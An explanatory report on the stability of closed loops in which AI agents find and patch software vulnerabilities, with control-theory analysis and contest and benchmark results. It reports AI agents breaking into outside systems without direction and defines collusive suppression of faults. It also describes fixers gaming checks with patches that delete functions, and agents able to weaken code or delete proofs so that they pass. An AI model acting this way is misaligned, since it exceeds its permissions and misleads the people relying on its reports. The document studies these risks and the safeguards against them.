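# Automated Agents That Find and Fix Software Faults: How Their Interaction Can Become Unstable

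## What are finder and fixer agents, and how far do they run without people?

Some software mistakes let an outsider crash a program, read its data or take over the machine it runs on. Security engineers call these mistakes vulnerabilities, and this report calls them faults for short. For decades, people found faults with the help of tools, and other people repaired them. Since about 2024, agents built on large language models (AI systems that write text and code and can operate other programs) have taken on more and more of both jobs. A *finder* is an agent that searches software for faults and reports them, often with a working attack as proof. A *fixer* is an agent that changes code or settings in response to a finding. The same model can do both jobs. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that one family of models increasingly writes, defends and attacks the same software.

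In most organisations, a person still approves the finder's output before it reaches the fixer, or the fixer's changes before they reach the public. Without that person, the two agents form a *closed loop* in which each acts on the other's output without human approval. The finder next searches code that includes the fixer's changes, so a mistake by one agent becomes input to the other.

That can cause failures that neither agent would produce alone. In an *oscillation*, each correction triggers the opposite one, so the software keeps switching between states. In a *cascading rollback*, a return to an earlier version disrupts other parts of the system, whose safeguards then undo further changes. In *collusive suppression*, the finder and fixer jointly let faults go unreported or unverified because both benefit.

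### One fault, once round the loop

A library that opens image files might read the number of bytes of pixel data from each file's header and copy that many bytes without checking that the file contains them. If the number is too large, the program reads memory it should not access.

The finder can look for faults by reading the source code or by *fuzzing*, which means running the program on huge numbers of slightly damaged files until one crashes it. After the first round of finding and fixing, the finder searches code that the fixer has changed, and the newest change is a natural place to start. People mostly set the direction of the search. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that scans open-source software, engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, and the system then widened the search by itself.

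Suspecting a fault is easy, so the finder next has to produce a *proof of vulnerability*, an input or test that triggers the fault when someone runs it. Here the proof is the damaged image file. A *referee*, a check separate from both agents, runs the file and decides whether the fault is real. The verdict depends on what counts as a vulnerability. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the rulebook for a contest between automated systems, counts only flaws that cause a crash that a supplied test program can reach. A referee using this rule would not count a flaw that does its damage without tripping a detector. Some strictness is still necessary, since only 118 of the 1,003 proofs generated by the winning system passed verification (Kim, Han and colleagues, *ATLANTIS*, 2025).

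The next step is triage, which means discarding duplicates, ranking the remaining findings and identifying who owns the code. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, a September 2026 account of the company's own find-and-fix operation, reports that 37 per cent of findings were duplicates and that agents could reproduce 19.5 per cent on a running system. People spot-checked the priorities, and an agent needed approval to write to the issue tracker.

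Triage can also depend on the fixer's earlier patches. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a repair system built to handle crashes from a continuous fuzzer, reruns every new crash against the patches it already has. If an old patch makes the crash go away, the system drops the report as a duplicate. This is efficient and works as long as the old patch is right. If the patch merely disabled a whole function, the system would also drop reports of unrelated faults inside that function.

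The fixer reads the finder's proof, the crash log and the surrounding code, then writes a change. For the image library, a good repair compares the number in the header with the real length of the file. Deleting the function that reads the header also stops the crash, but it is a bad repair. During development of PatchIsland, some of its agents quickly produced bad patches that removed functions or returned early, so the designers ran the more reliable agents first. A repair can also leave part of the original fault open (a *residual fault*) or create a new one (an *induced fault*). Separate experiments measure how often agents do either.

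The referee then rebuilds the program, runs the proof again to confirm that the crash is gone, and runs the project's tests to see whether anything else broke. Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes these checks "plausible", and warn that it may still be incorrect, since no automatic check can establish correctness for large software. People are usually most involved at the next step, when the patch becomes a *pull request*, a proposed change that a developer reads and then merges or declines.

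After developers merge a patch, the new version still has to reach the machines that run the software, which can take months. A person or program then monitors error rates and speed, and may run the old proof against the live system. OpenAI tried this and found a gap between the patches developers had merged and the patches running on its machines. It therefore kept automatic reopening of issues switched off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays. A checker that tests too early finds the fault still there, reopens the issue and sets the fixer to work on something it has already repaired.

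If monitoring suggests that the change did harm, the last step is a *rollback*, a return to the earlier version. An on-call engineer often makes that decision, though automated release systems can too. The rollback restores whatever worked before, but it also restores the original fault, which the finder can then find again.

### 2016: a closed loop that charged for patches

All of this has run without people at least once, in a contest ten years ago. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists seven systems, 96 rounds and nearly $4 million in prizes. Each system defended its own copies of the same small network services, which contained planted faults. It could replace a service with a repaired version and launch proofs of vulnerability at its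 rivals' copies. It could also download the rivals' repaired versions and search them for faults, old or new. So finders worked on what fixers had just produced, round after round, although the finder and the fixer belonged to opposing teams.

DARPA's organisers worried about an obvious cheat: a service that does nothing is perfectly secure. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the formula they chose for each service in each round:

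score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the worse of two measures: how many functional tests the replacement passed, and how much extra time, memory or disk space it needed. Overhead of up to 5 per cent carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival broke the service that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose towards 2 with the share of rivals that the system's own attack defeated. Because the three scores were multiplied together, a patch that broke the service also lost the points for security and evaluation. Each replacement also meant a full round at zero availability, while rivals inspected the new version.

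Suppose a service has *n* rounds left, rivals would break the unpatched version in a share *p* of them, and the evaluation term is the same with or without a patch. Leaving the service alone scores an average of 2 − *p* per round, or *n*(2 − *p*) in total. A perfect patch scores nothing in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 2(*n* − 1) in total. Patching is therefore better only when *np* > 2, meaning that rivals would be expected to break the unpatched service in more than two of the remaining rounds. With 20 rounds left, the threshold is a successful attack in one round out of ten. If the patch also reduces availability by 5 per cent, the threshold nearly doubles.

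The teams noticed this, and some told the organisers afterwards that they had postponed replacements and avoided replacing anything twice. Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 services, and Price and colleagues conclude that waiting for an attack before patching would have scored better than patching in advance.

A system that never patched and never attacked would also have scored well. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from the published score data that it would have collected 258,500 points, more than the 254,452 of the team that finished third. The winner, Mayhem, was inactive for roughly the last 30 rounds. fuzyll's estimate is probably somewhat high, because some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have succeeded against an idle machine, and fuzyll could not audit the organisers' scoring.

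One team in the final had programmed its system to restore the original version of a service whenever the replacement showed poor availability. In some rounds, a different service on the same machine used so much processor time that everything slowed down. The system misidentified its own patches as the cause and automatically reverted them, even though they were working correctly, which put the vulnerable code back.

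Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a fault that another team's repair had accidentally created. They did find that one team had deliberately put a decoy in most of its replacements. The decoy looked like an easy flaw to exploit but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several rival systems wasted attacks on it. A fixer's output can evidently mislead a finder that reads it.

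### 2025: real code, but only one lap

The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source projects in C and Java instead of toy services. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that the final lasted around 143 hours and involved seven systems and 53 projects, with no human access to the systems while they ran. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

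The organisers had planted 63 faults. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. DARPA's advertised patching rate of 68 per cent is a share of all the planted faults, though the announcement's main text mistakenly calls it a share of the faults identified. The systems patched 80 per cent of the planted faults they found. They also found 18 real faults that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. Patches arrived after 45 minutes on average.

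DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than patches. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on somebody else's bug report or a bundle linking these. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 faults that the systems patched (43 planted, 11 real). That is not much money for a security repair, even though it includes the expense of seven teams duplicating one another's work.

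The contest's final checked patches more thoroughly than its semifinal. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a fault it had proved itself. In the final, Zhang and colleagues report, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so a patch that blocked one input but let similar inputs trigger the fault would fail. People also reviewed patches by hand after the round ended.

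The penalty for mistakes, on the other hand, had become small. A team with half its submissions wrong lost 6 per cent of its score on a project, and Theori placed third with an accuracy of only 44 per cent. No live services were involved, so a bad patch could not take one down.

The 2025 contest also differed from the 2016 contest in a larger way. Kim and colleagues note that the organisers validated each patch separately against the original code, so the finder never searched the repaired program. The contest showed that machines can go from discovery to repair without human help, which was a real achievement. But each fault went through the process only once, so oscillation was impossible, and there was no deployed version to roll back. The 2025 results therefore provide very little evidence about stability, and the older, cruder contest provides more.

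### Late 2026: able to run alone, seldom left alone

The best single source on the current state of the art is a November 2026 survey, *SoK*. Lbath, Suri and colleagues reviewed more than 50,000 sources and rated what language-model systems have demonstrably done, using a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. At A0 the system contributes nothing. At A1 it advises, and at A2 it carries out steps that a person specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target without intervention, and at A5 it also picks its own targets and keeps going for long periods. A level counts only if most of the results hold up.

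By October 2025, agents had reached A4 on real software in all four tasks that the survey rates (finding faults, proving them, patching, and checking patches). Finding and proving have since reached A5 unintentionally, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026 without human direction, using faults they had discovered along the way. Models that anyone can download now match expert accuracy at finding and proving faults, but only systems reserved for selected partners do so at patching. Checking patches, the referee's job, is the only safeguard against a bad repair in a closed loop, but it has the weakest evidence, with most results coming from the developers themselves.

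A pipeline could earn A4 in every task without being a closed loop, because the survey does not lower a rating when a person checks the results afterwards, and it does not rate deployment at all. A developer could still be approving every patch, and that is roughly how the published examples work in practice.

OpenAI's operation, which the company calls a Defense Factory, is among the most automated on record. Its agents wrote all the patches, people reviewed them before deployment, and developers later rolled back 0.53 per cent. That low rate reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agents', and it excludes bad patches that nobody noticed. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* also gives two examples from other companies. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, has agents working across 128 code repositories and preparing patches for review. At Ramp, a financial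 software company, agents found and patched about 100 issues in six days, and people reviewed the pull requests.

None of these firms reports letting agents merge and release security repairs without approval. Others may do so without reporting it, but documented cases seem to be few and small. In the closest case, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked an agent in September 2026 to fix the security problems on his personal website. He recounts in *The Defender’s Window* that over about an hour it changed live settings, removed an old code library and moved the site to a different host. The owner of a single site can accept the risk of such changes more easily than a bank could.

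Meanwhile, finders have advanced faster than fixers. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 public records of new vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, though they caution that few records include the tool used to find the vulnerability. In a sample of coordinated disclosures, the yearly median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days over ten years. The share of reports that lead to a fix varies greatly between programmes, as these figures from the same survey show.

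| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google), selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–23, bulk reports, fixed within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, bulk reports after an outside firm's review | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, bulk reports | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, bulk reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

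The two Anthropic rows come from the company's public ledger of faults that its models have found in other people's software. Together they list 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, about one in eight. Reports that an outside firm reviewed first were about five times as likely to lead to a fix as those Anthropic sent directly, but most of the faults in both groups remain unfixed.

AI is not to blame for the whole backlog, since syzbot, an automated fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, had a similar record before language models came along. The programmes also differ in the age, severity and validity of what they report, so the table cannot show that sending reports in bulk keeps them from being fixed. The volume of reports has grown, however. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*, from June 2026, describes defenders as overwhelmed by the number of faults found, where the difficulty used to be finding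 them.

This puts pressure on the people who review patches. OpenAI argues that fleets of attacking agents will exploit a weakness long before a response that involves a human can fix it. It advises other firms to start with small batches and full review, then remove repeated manual steps as they come to trust the results.

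## When does a loop of finding and fixing settle, and when does it swing or grow?

Once a firm has removed the last manual step, whether the loop settles, swings or grows depends on how strongly and how quickly each agent reacts to the other. Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in thermostats and autopilots, and a small part of their control theory is enough to work out when a loop settles. Nobody seems to have published measured values for a finder and fixer running unattended, so the examples use invented round numbers.

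### New faults from old repairs

Suppose the finder reports 100 faults, the fixer repairs all of them, and each repair creates *r* induced faults on average. The next round starts with 100*r* faults, the round after that with 100*r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total number of repairs is

100 + 100*r* + 100*r*² + … = 100 / (1 − *r*)

| Induced faults per repair (*r*) | Total repairs | Rounds until less than one fault is left on average |
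|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 1 or more | no end | never |

At *r* = 1 the backlog stays at 100, and at 1.1 it reaches 259 after ten rounds. The total number of repairs also rises steeply as *r* approaches 1 from below, doubling to 2,000 between 0.9 and 0.95. A firm that estimates *r* at 0.9 and is slightly wrong could need twice as many repairs as it expected, or never clear the backlog.

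These are averages, so a small trial can go well by luck. Suppose a repair creates two new faults 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise, so that *r* = 1.2. The chain of repairs from one finding still dies out with probability *p*, where *p* = 0.4 + 0.6*p*², which gives two thirds. A trial on three faults would therefore end with no faults left about 30 per cent of the time. With 100 faults, the chance is practically zero.

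Residual faults were in the software before the repair, so they can't make the backlog grow without limit, as induced faults can. A failed repair returns the same fault to the queue without adding a new one. If half of all attempts fail, fixing 100 faults takes 200 attempts on average, and if every attempt fails, the backlog stays at 100.

However, failed repairs make induced faults more dangerous because each extra attempt can introduce new ones. If a share *q* of attempts leaves the fault open and each attempt creates *r* new faults, then each attempt replaces one fault with *q* + *r* faults on average, and the backlog shrinks only if *q* + *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.7 and no failures, the loop needs 333 repairs. If 40 per cent of attempts also fail, the sum is 1.1 and the backlog grows.

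All this assumes that the finder catches every induced fault. Suppose it catches only half, and *r* is 1.2. The fixer then receives 0.6 new reports per repair, so the loop stops after 250 repairs. Those repairs create 300 faults, of which the finder reports 150. The other 150 remain in the software, which started with 100. A weak finder can therefore make a harmful fixer look stable to a firm that watches only the length of the queue.

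The balance between help and harm also shifts as the software improves. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates the share of failing outputs that a revision repairs (correction) from the share of working outputs that it breaks (corruption). If 75 per cent of the outputs already work, the correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate for the revision to repair more outputs than it breaks. At 95 per cent, it must be more than nineteen times as high. So a fixer that revises everything, or that acts on many false reports, can start out useful and become harmful even if its correction and corruption rates stay the same. If it repaired 60 per cent of broken programs and broke 8 per cent of working ones in every round, the share of working programs would rise to about 88 per cent and then level off.

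### Corrections that arrive late

Some repairs change a setting, not code. Take a filter that screens requests to a website. If it is too lax, attacks get through, and if it is too strict, it blocks customers. Let *x* be the distance between the filter's strictness and the right level, with positive numbers for too strict. In each round, the fixer takes a reading and subtracts *k* times the error. Because changes take time to reach the machines and show up in the measurements, the reading is *d* rounds old:

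*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *k* is the *gain*, which means how strongly the agent reacts to a given error, and *d* is the *delay*, the number of rounds between a change and the moment its effect informs the next change. The error dies away from every starting point if, and only if,

0 < *k* < 2 cos(*d*π / (2*d* + 1))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this result to Levin and May (1976) and to Kuruklis, and extends it to pairs of linked quantities. The limit on the gain falls from 2 with no delay to 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two rounds, and 0.285 with five.

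Suppose the filter has been 10 units too strict for some time, and a fixer with a gain of 0.8 starts work.

| Round | No delay | Delay of one round | Delay of two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

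With no delay, the filter is nearly right after two rounds. With a delay of one round, it swings between too strict and too lax, but the peaks shrink from 7.6 to 5.5 and then 3.8. With a delay of two rounds, the same fixer overshoots further each time it reverses direction, and by round 13 the filter is 32 units too lax. The fixer starts by subtracting 8 units three times in a row, because the first three readings all date from before its first correction took effect. By the time a reading reflects that correction, the filter is already far too lax.

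At the limit, a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting *x*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ, where *z* may be a complex number, turns the equation into *k* = *z*ᵈ(1 − *z*). The error dies away if every solution *z* has a size below 1. On the boundary, *z* has size 1 and some angle ω, so 1 − *z* has size 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal *k*. Since *k* is a positive real number, the angles of *z*ᵈ and 1 − *z* must cancel, which first happens at ω = π/(2*d* + 1). This gives *k* = 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), which equals the cosine above. Matsunaga's proof also shows that the loop does not become stable again at any higher gain.

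At the limit, one full swing takes 4*d* + 2 rounds, or six rounds for a delay of one and ten for a delay of two. An operator who sees a setting swing about every ten rounds could reasonably suspect a delay of about two.

The delay is measured in rounds, so running rounds more often can make a stable loop unstable. Suppose changes take a day to reach every machine, and the fixer removes half of the measured error each round. With one round a day, the delay is one round and the limit on the fraction removed is 1, so the loop settles. If the firm speeds up its agents to one round an hour without speeding up deployment, the delay becomes 24 rounds and the limit falls to about 0.06. Removing half the error each round now exceeds the limit, so the swings grow. The same mismatch between agent speed and deployment speed caused OpenAI's trouble with checks that ran before patches had reached its machines.

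Lowering the gain is the obvious remedy, but it can leave the filter further from the right level. If something keeps pushing the filter away from that level by *g* units a round, a stable loop with gain *k* settles *g*/*k* units away from it. With a push of 2 units, a gain of 0.4 leaves the filter 5 units off, and a gain of 0.2 leaves it 10 units off.

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies the same delay equation to groups of language-model agents that discuss a claim while a verifier corrects them late. In the equation, swings above the limit grow without end, which is unrealistic because a real filter cannot get stricter than blocking everything. Itkin also simulated a version in which corrections level off for large errors, and lasting swings still appeared at the first gain tested above the predicted limit.

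The experiments with actual language models are harder to interpret. Itkin gave groups of agents eight numerical questions and had an outside program suggest corrections to their estimates, with a gain of 0.5. The loop should settle if the gain is below 2 when corrections are immediate, but the limit falls to 0.285 when they arrive five rounds late, so the delayed loop should swing. Estimates landed on both sides of the right answer in at least 96 per cent of delayed runs for five of the six models, and in 58 per cent for the sixth. With immediate corrections, this happened in 4 per cent of runs for one model and never for the others.

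This result is weaker support than it looks, because the program imposed the equation and the prompt told the agents to follow its suggestions. It is mainly evidence that language models can pass a swing along. In a later test with 400 factual questions, another copy of the model acted as verifier and wrote its own feedback. Itkin could not determine whether a five-round delay made the errors vary more or less, largely because the agents so often declined to answer. It is still unknown whether agents follow anything like this equation when nobody builds it in.

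### Two agents correcting the same error

When there is no delay, a fixer with a gain slightly above 1 still settles. With a gain of 1.2, it overshoots a little, so each error is −0.2 times the last, and an error of 10 becomes −2 and then 0.4. If a second agent with the same gain acts on the same reading at the same moment, the two together subtract 2.4 times the error. Each error is then −1.4 times the last, and 10 becomes −14, then 19.6, then −27.4.

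Testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. Itkin proves more generally that when two corrective influences have the same delay, their gains add up and the sum has to stay below the limit. With a delay of two rounds, two agents with a gain of 0.4 each would settle if they ran separately, but together they have the gain of 0.8 that made the filter's swings grow. In the example without delay, taking turns would help, because an agent that waited for a fresh reading would find an error of −2 and reduce it to 0.4.

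*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes how this could happen between two companies that know little about each other's systems. Company A runs an application on two virtual servers rented from company B. Once a minute, A's load balancer checks each server's recent response times and shifts more of the next minute's traffic to the less loaded one. This works well as long as the servers behave consistently.

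They do not, because B is trying to save electricity. Once a minute, B's power manager measures how busy each processor has been, then slows down the underused ones and speeds up the overused ones. A does not know about this. B's system is stable too, as long as the power manager's actions do not affect the load on a server.

Suppose server 1 is slightly busier than server 2. A moves some traffic away from it, while B speeds it up. Either response alone would have brought the servers closer to balance, but together they overcorrect, and server 1 is now underused by more than it was overused. In the next minute, A sends back more traffic than it moved away, and B slows the processor by more than it sped it up. The swings grow until all the traffic is jumping between the two servers, with half the capacity idle at any moment. With more than two servers, the loss could be greater.

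This happens only when the two systems act at about the same time. Ford expects they eventually will, because clocks that run at slightly different rates drift in and out of step. The drift would also make the problem hard to reproduce, since the systems would behave well together most of the time.

Ford calls the example "perhaps contrived" and accepts that developers might catch the problem in testing. His thought experiment shows that two well-designed controllers can fail together, but not that they often do. Still, the conflict is realistic. *No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) had already examined five kinds of commercially available power controller. One packs virtual machines onto fewer servers to save energy, and others slow servers down to stay within a power budget. If slowing a server makes it look underused, the packing controller may add more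 work to it, in what the paper calls a "vicious cycle". Two other controllers adjust the same processor setting for different purposes, so one can overwrite the other's safety limit and let the server overheat. Two repair agents that edit the same configuration file could similarly overwrite each other's changes.

Some of these conflicts can be found without measuring any gains. In *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, Abdelzaher (2008) draws an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects, marks it plus if the two move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions, and multiplies the signs around each loop. The loop resists a change if the product is negative and reinforces it if the product is positive.

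His example is a web server with two controllers. One lowers the processor's speed when the server is underused, and the other admits fewer requests when responses are slow. Each forms a negative loop. Together, though, a slower processor makes responses slower, so the second controller admits fewer requests. That leaves the server even less busy, and the first controller slows the processor again. The product around this larger loop is positive, and throughput keeps falling without swinging.

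A loop with a negative sign can still be unstable. Abdelzaher also considers two policies that react to slow responses, one by raising processor speed and the other by switching on more machines. The combined loop is still negative, but it could be unstable for the same reason that two fixers with a gain of 1.2 are.

Engineers can deal with such problems if they know how all the controllers work, but Ford worries that cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep this secret. *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* (Kansal, Liu and colleagues, 2009) reports that designing controllers jointly is often impossible because nobody can see inside all of them. A company that buys its finder from one supplier and its fixer from another would probably have the same problem.

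### The small-gain condition

In 1966, the control theorist George Zames proved a result that requires much less knowledge of the parts. For any system that turns an input into an output, let γ be the largest factor by which the output can exceed the input in size. If two systems are each stable alone and feed into each other, the loop is stable whenever

γ₁ × γ₂ < 1

The theorem requires a disturbance to shrink each time it travels around the loop. A disturbance of size *w* is at most γ₁γ₂*w* after one lap and (γ₁γ₂)²*w* after two, so its total effect is at most *w*/(1 − γ₁γ₂). This is the same sum as for induced faults. If a fixer creates 1.2 faults per repair and the finder reports half of them, the product is 0.6. This comparison is rough, because the theorem needs worst-case gains and 1.2 is only an average.

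One agent may have a gain above 1 if the other's gain is low enough to offset it. The delay does not matter, because it postpones a disturbance without enlarging it. In principle, two suppliers could each publish their agent's gain and keep everything else secret, but each published figure would have to hold for every possible input.

A loop can fail the small-gain condition and still be stable. For example, a setting might move halfway back to its right level each round without help. A constant push of 1 unit a round would leave it 2 units off, so its gain is 2. An agent that subtracts the whole measured error each round has a gain of 1. The product of the gains is 2, so the loop fails the test, but it still settles, with an error of 10 becoming −5 and then 2.5. If the agent added the error by mistake, 10 would become 15 and then 22.5. The two loops have the same gains, and the condition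 does not depend on the signs, so the stable loop could not pass unless the unstable one passed too.

The theorem also doesn't cover the filter, which stays wherever the last change left it. The theorem requires a finite gain, and the filter doesn't have one because a constant push moves it further and further away. The delay formula proves that the filter can still be kept stable. A product above 1 is only a reason to examine a loop more closely.

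### Where software departs from the equations

Lowering the gain has no obvious equivalent for code, because a fixer can correct 40 per cent of the error in a filter but cannot apply 40 per cent of a patch. It could, however, make fewer edits per round. Because edits are discrete, two agents can also switch between the same two versions indefinitely, which the delay equation permits only exactly at the stability limit. The equations also have only one resting point, but a real service may have a second, in which an overload sustains itself.

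Language-model loops do not automatically swing, either. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) divides them into loops that converge, cycle between a few states or wander. Its experiments produced convergence and wandering but no sustained cycling, and it suggests trying alternating instructions or adversarial constraints to produce cycling. A finder and fixer with opposing goals are closer to those conditions than the prompts in the experiments were, but whether they would cycle is uncertain.

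Agents also have memory. The fixer in the delay equation acts on one old reading, while a language-model agent may have the full text of earlier rounds in its input. That text might lead it to stop after reversing the same change twice, or to repeat an earlier mistake that is still there. Reitich tested whether history matters by chaining two steps and checking whether their separate success rates could predict the combined result. The predictions were close on average but off by as much as 13 percentage points in one group of tasks, and Reitich advises against assuming that separately measured steps combine.

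The hardest problem is measuring the gain. For a filter, the gain is the size of the correction divided by the size of the error. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats a language model correcting its own output as a control system. It records each error as a type, a severity and a location, while the correction is a new prompt. The error and the correction have no common unit, so the gain can't be calculated by dividing one by the other.

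Even when researchers can count outcomes, the counts depend on the conditions of the experiment. Reitich asked a Llama model to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model was also given material written by a Mistral model, it broke 100, although the programs, instructions and tests were the same. A finder's report is also material from another agent. If it has a similar effect, a fixer's gain will depend on which finder it works with, and testing the two separately to apply the small-gain condition could give the wrong answer. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its parameters for error growth apply only to a particular model, decoding rule, class of prompts and evaluator, and it leaves estimating them to future work.

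The number of induced faults per repair is easier to determine than *k*, because it only requires comparing the faults in a program before and after a change.

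## How often does a repair leave the fault open or create a new one?

Making that comparison strictly would require a complete list of the program's faults, which nobody has for real software. Researchers instead attack a repaired program in whatever ways they can think of and count the attacks that succeed. Several groups did this in 2026 and learned much more about residual faults than about induced ones, because someone checking for a residual fault already knows what to look for.

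### A finder that attacks every repair

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) came closest to running a closed loop under controlled conditions. Its system, P2Patch, worked on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The agents received the source code, the type of weakness and the suspect lines, but not the official fix or any published exploit, and they had no web access.

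The finder first has three attempts to write a working proof of vulnerability. The fixer then changes the code until that proof fails. Next, the finder tries to exploit the same weakness in the patched program in a different way. A new proof that works is a *bypass*, and every later patch must block it. The finder gets at most four such rounds. In each, the fixer has to block the original proof and the newest bypass. At the end, the system reruns the bypasses from the rounds in between and rejects the patch if even one still works.

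A separate program, rather than either agent, determines the result. It runs each proof and records whether the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the test was inconclusive. Time-outs and failed builds count as inconclusive, because counting them as blocked would let a fixer succeed by breaking the build.

The referee also restores the original files if the finder edits the program's own code or the fixer edits or deletes a proof. Without this rule, the finder could weaken the program to make it easier to break, and the fixer could pass by deleting the proof. Two people reviewed each finished patch, but nobody intervened between rounds.

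Iranmanesh and colleagues use plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives, to illustrate why a second attack is needed. An archive can contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where the two dots mean "one folder up". The library used to write such a file outside the folder the user had chosen.

In 2016, the developers added a check that every file's full path begins with the path of the destination folder. If the user unpacks into `/tmp/x/target`, the check rejects `../escape.txt`, which leads to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. But it accepts `../target_EVIL/f`, which leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, because that path begins with `/tmp/x/target` even though it is in a different folder.

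Running the original attack again could not have exposed this gap. In P2Patch, `../escape.txt` would be the original proof and `../target_EVIL/f` a bypass, and the fixer would have to block both from then on. The project's developers closed the gap only in 2025, by requiring the path to begin with `/tmp/x/target/`, including the final slash. When a language model repaired plexus-utils in a single pass during the experiment, it avoided the developers' mistake, and its patch blocked the neighbouring folder too.

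### How well the patches held up

In 41 of the 101 runs, the finder bypassed a patch that had already blocked the original proof. It found 68 bypasses in all.

| Round | Patches attacked | Patches bypassed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The finder's success rate does not fall in later rounds, but it could stay level even if each patch made the next attack harder. A run reaches round four only if the finder has already succeeded three times, so the late rounds contain mostly vulnerabilities that are hard to close. Eight runs are also too few to show a trend either way. The bypass count may be a little high, because the referee threw out only exact repeats and some of the remaining bypasses may be minor variants of earlier ones.

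Iranmanesh and colleagues report that the fixer's corrections converged in every run that entered repair, meaning that the fixer blocked the proofs it was given within the three checks it was allowed. But the contest between the agents did not always settle. In four runs the finder still found a bypass in round four, and although the fixer blocked it, nobody attacked the final repair.

The researchers tested the final patches against 324 attacks that they wrote by hand and hid from both agents. Each attack works on the original program and fails against the official fix. For the average vulnerability, a single-pass repair blocked 78.1 per cent of the attacks and the full protocol blocked 84.7 per cent. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 a case. The share of attacks blocked was the same for 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, higher for 17 and lower for three. More than half of the average gain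 came from attacking the patches, a step that never lowered this share for any vulnerability. The rest came from giving the fixer a working exploit at the start.

Even so, 22 of the 98 patches that passed every check and the human review let through at least one attack that the official fix stops. In at least 18 of those cases, the rounds had ended because the finder could not produce another bypass, which looks the same from inside the loop as a successful repair.

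The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, for both agents. With three other models, the finder bypassed patches in 31 to 47 per cent of runs. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate and also produced the best final patches, presumably because a stronger finder attacked them. The agents converged less reliably with GPT-5.6-luna. Its fixer ran out of corrections in five runs, and reviewers rejected 26 of its finished patches.

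These results don't measure induced faults. The finder searched only for new routes to the original weakness, so it could have missed unrelated faults that the patches created. The projects' own tests or the reviewers could have caught some of those faults, but nobody attacked the patches to find them.

### Stopping the crash is the easy part

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 faults in C and C++ programs. They chose faults whose correct repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so that an agent could not succeed just by patching the spot where the program failed. They also moved old faults into newer code and rewrote the code around them. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the developers' patches.

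On average, the agents stopped the supplied crash in 83.1 per cent of tasks, but they solved only 45.3 per cent when Shen and colleagues also tested the repairs with related attacks, harmless inputs and the project's own tests. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2 per cent of the crashes. Its score dropped to 81.7 per cent when it also had to block related attacks, and to 59.2 per cent when the program also had to keep working properly. Spending up to five times as much per task raised the 59.2 per cent by only about two percentage points. No agent solved any of the 67 hardest tasks.

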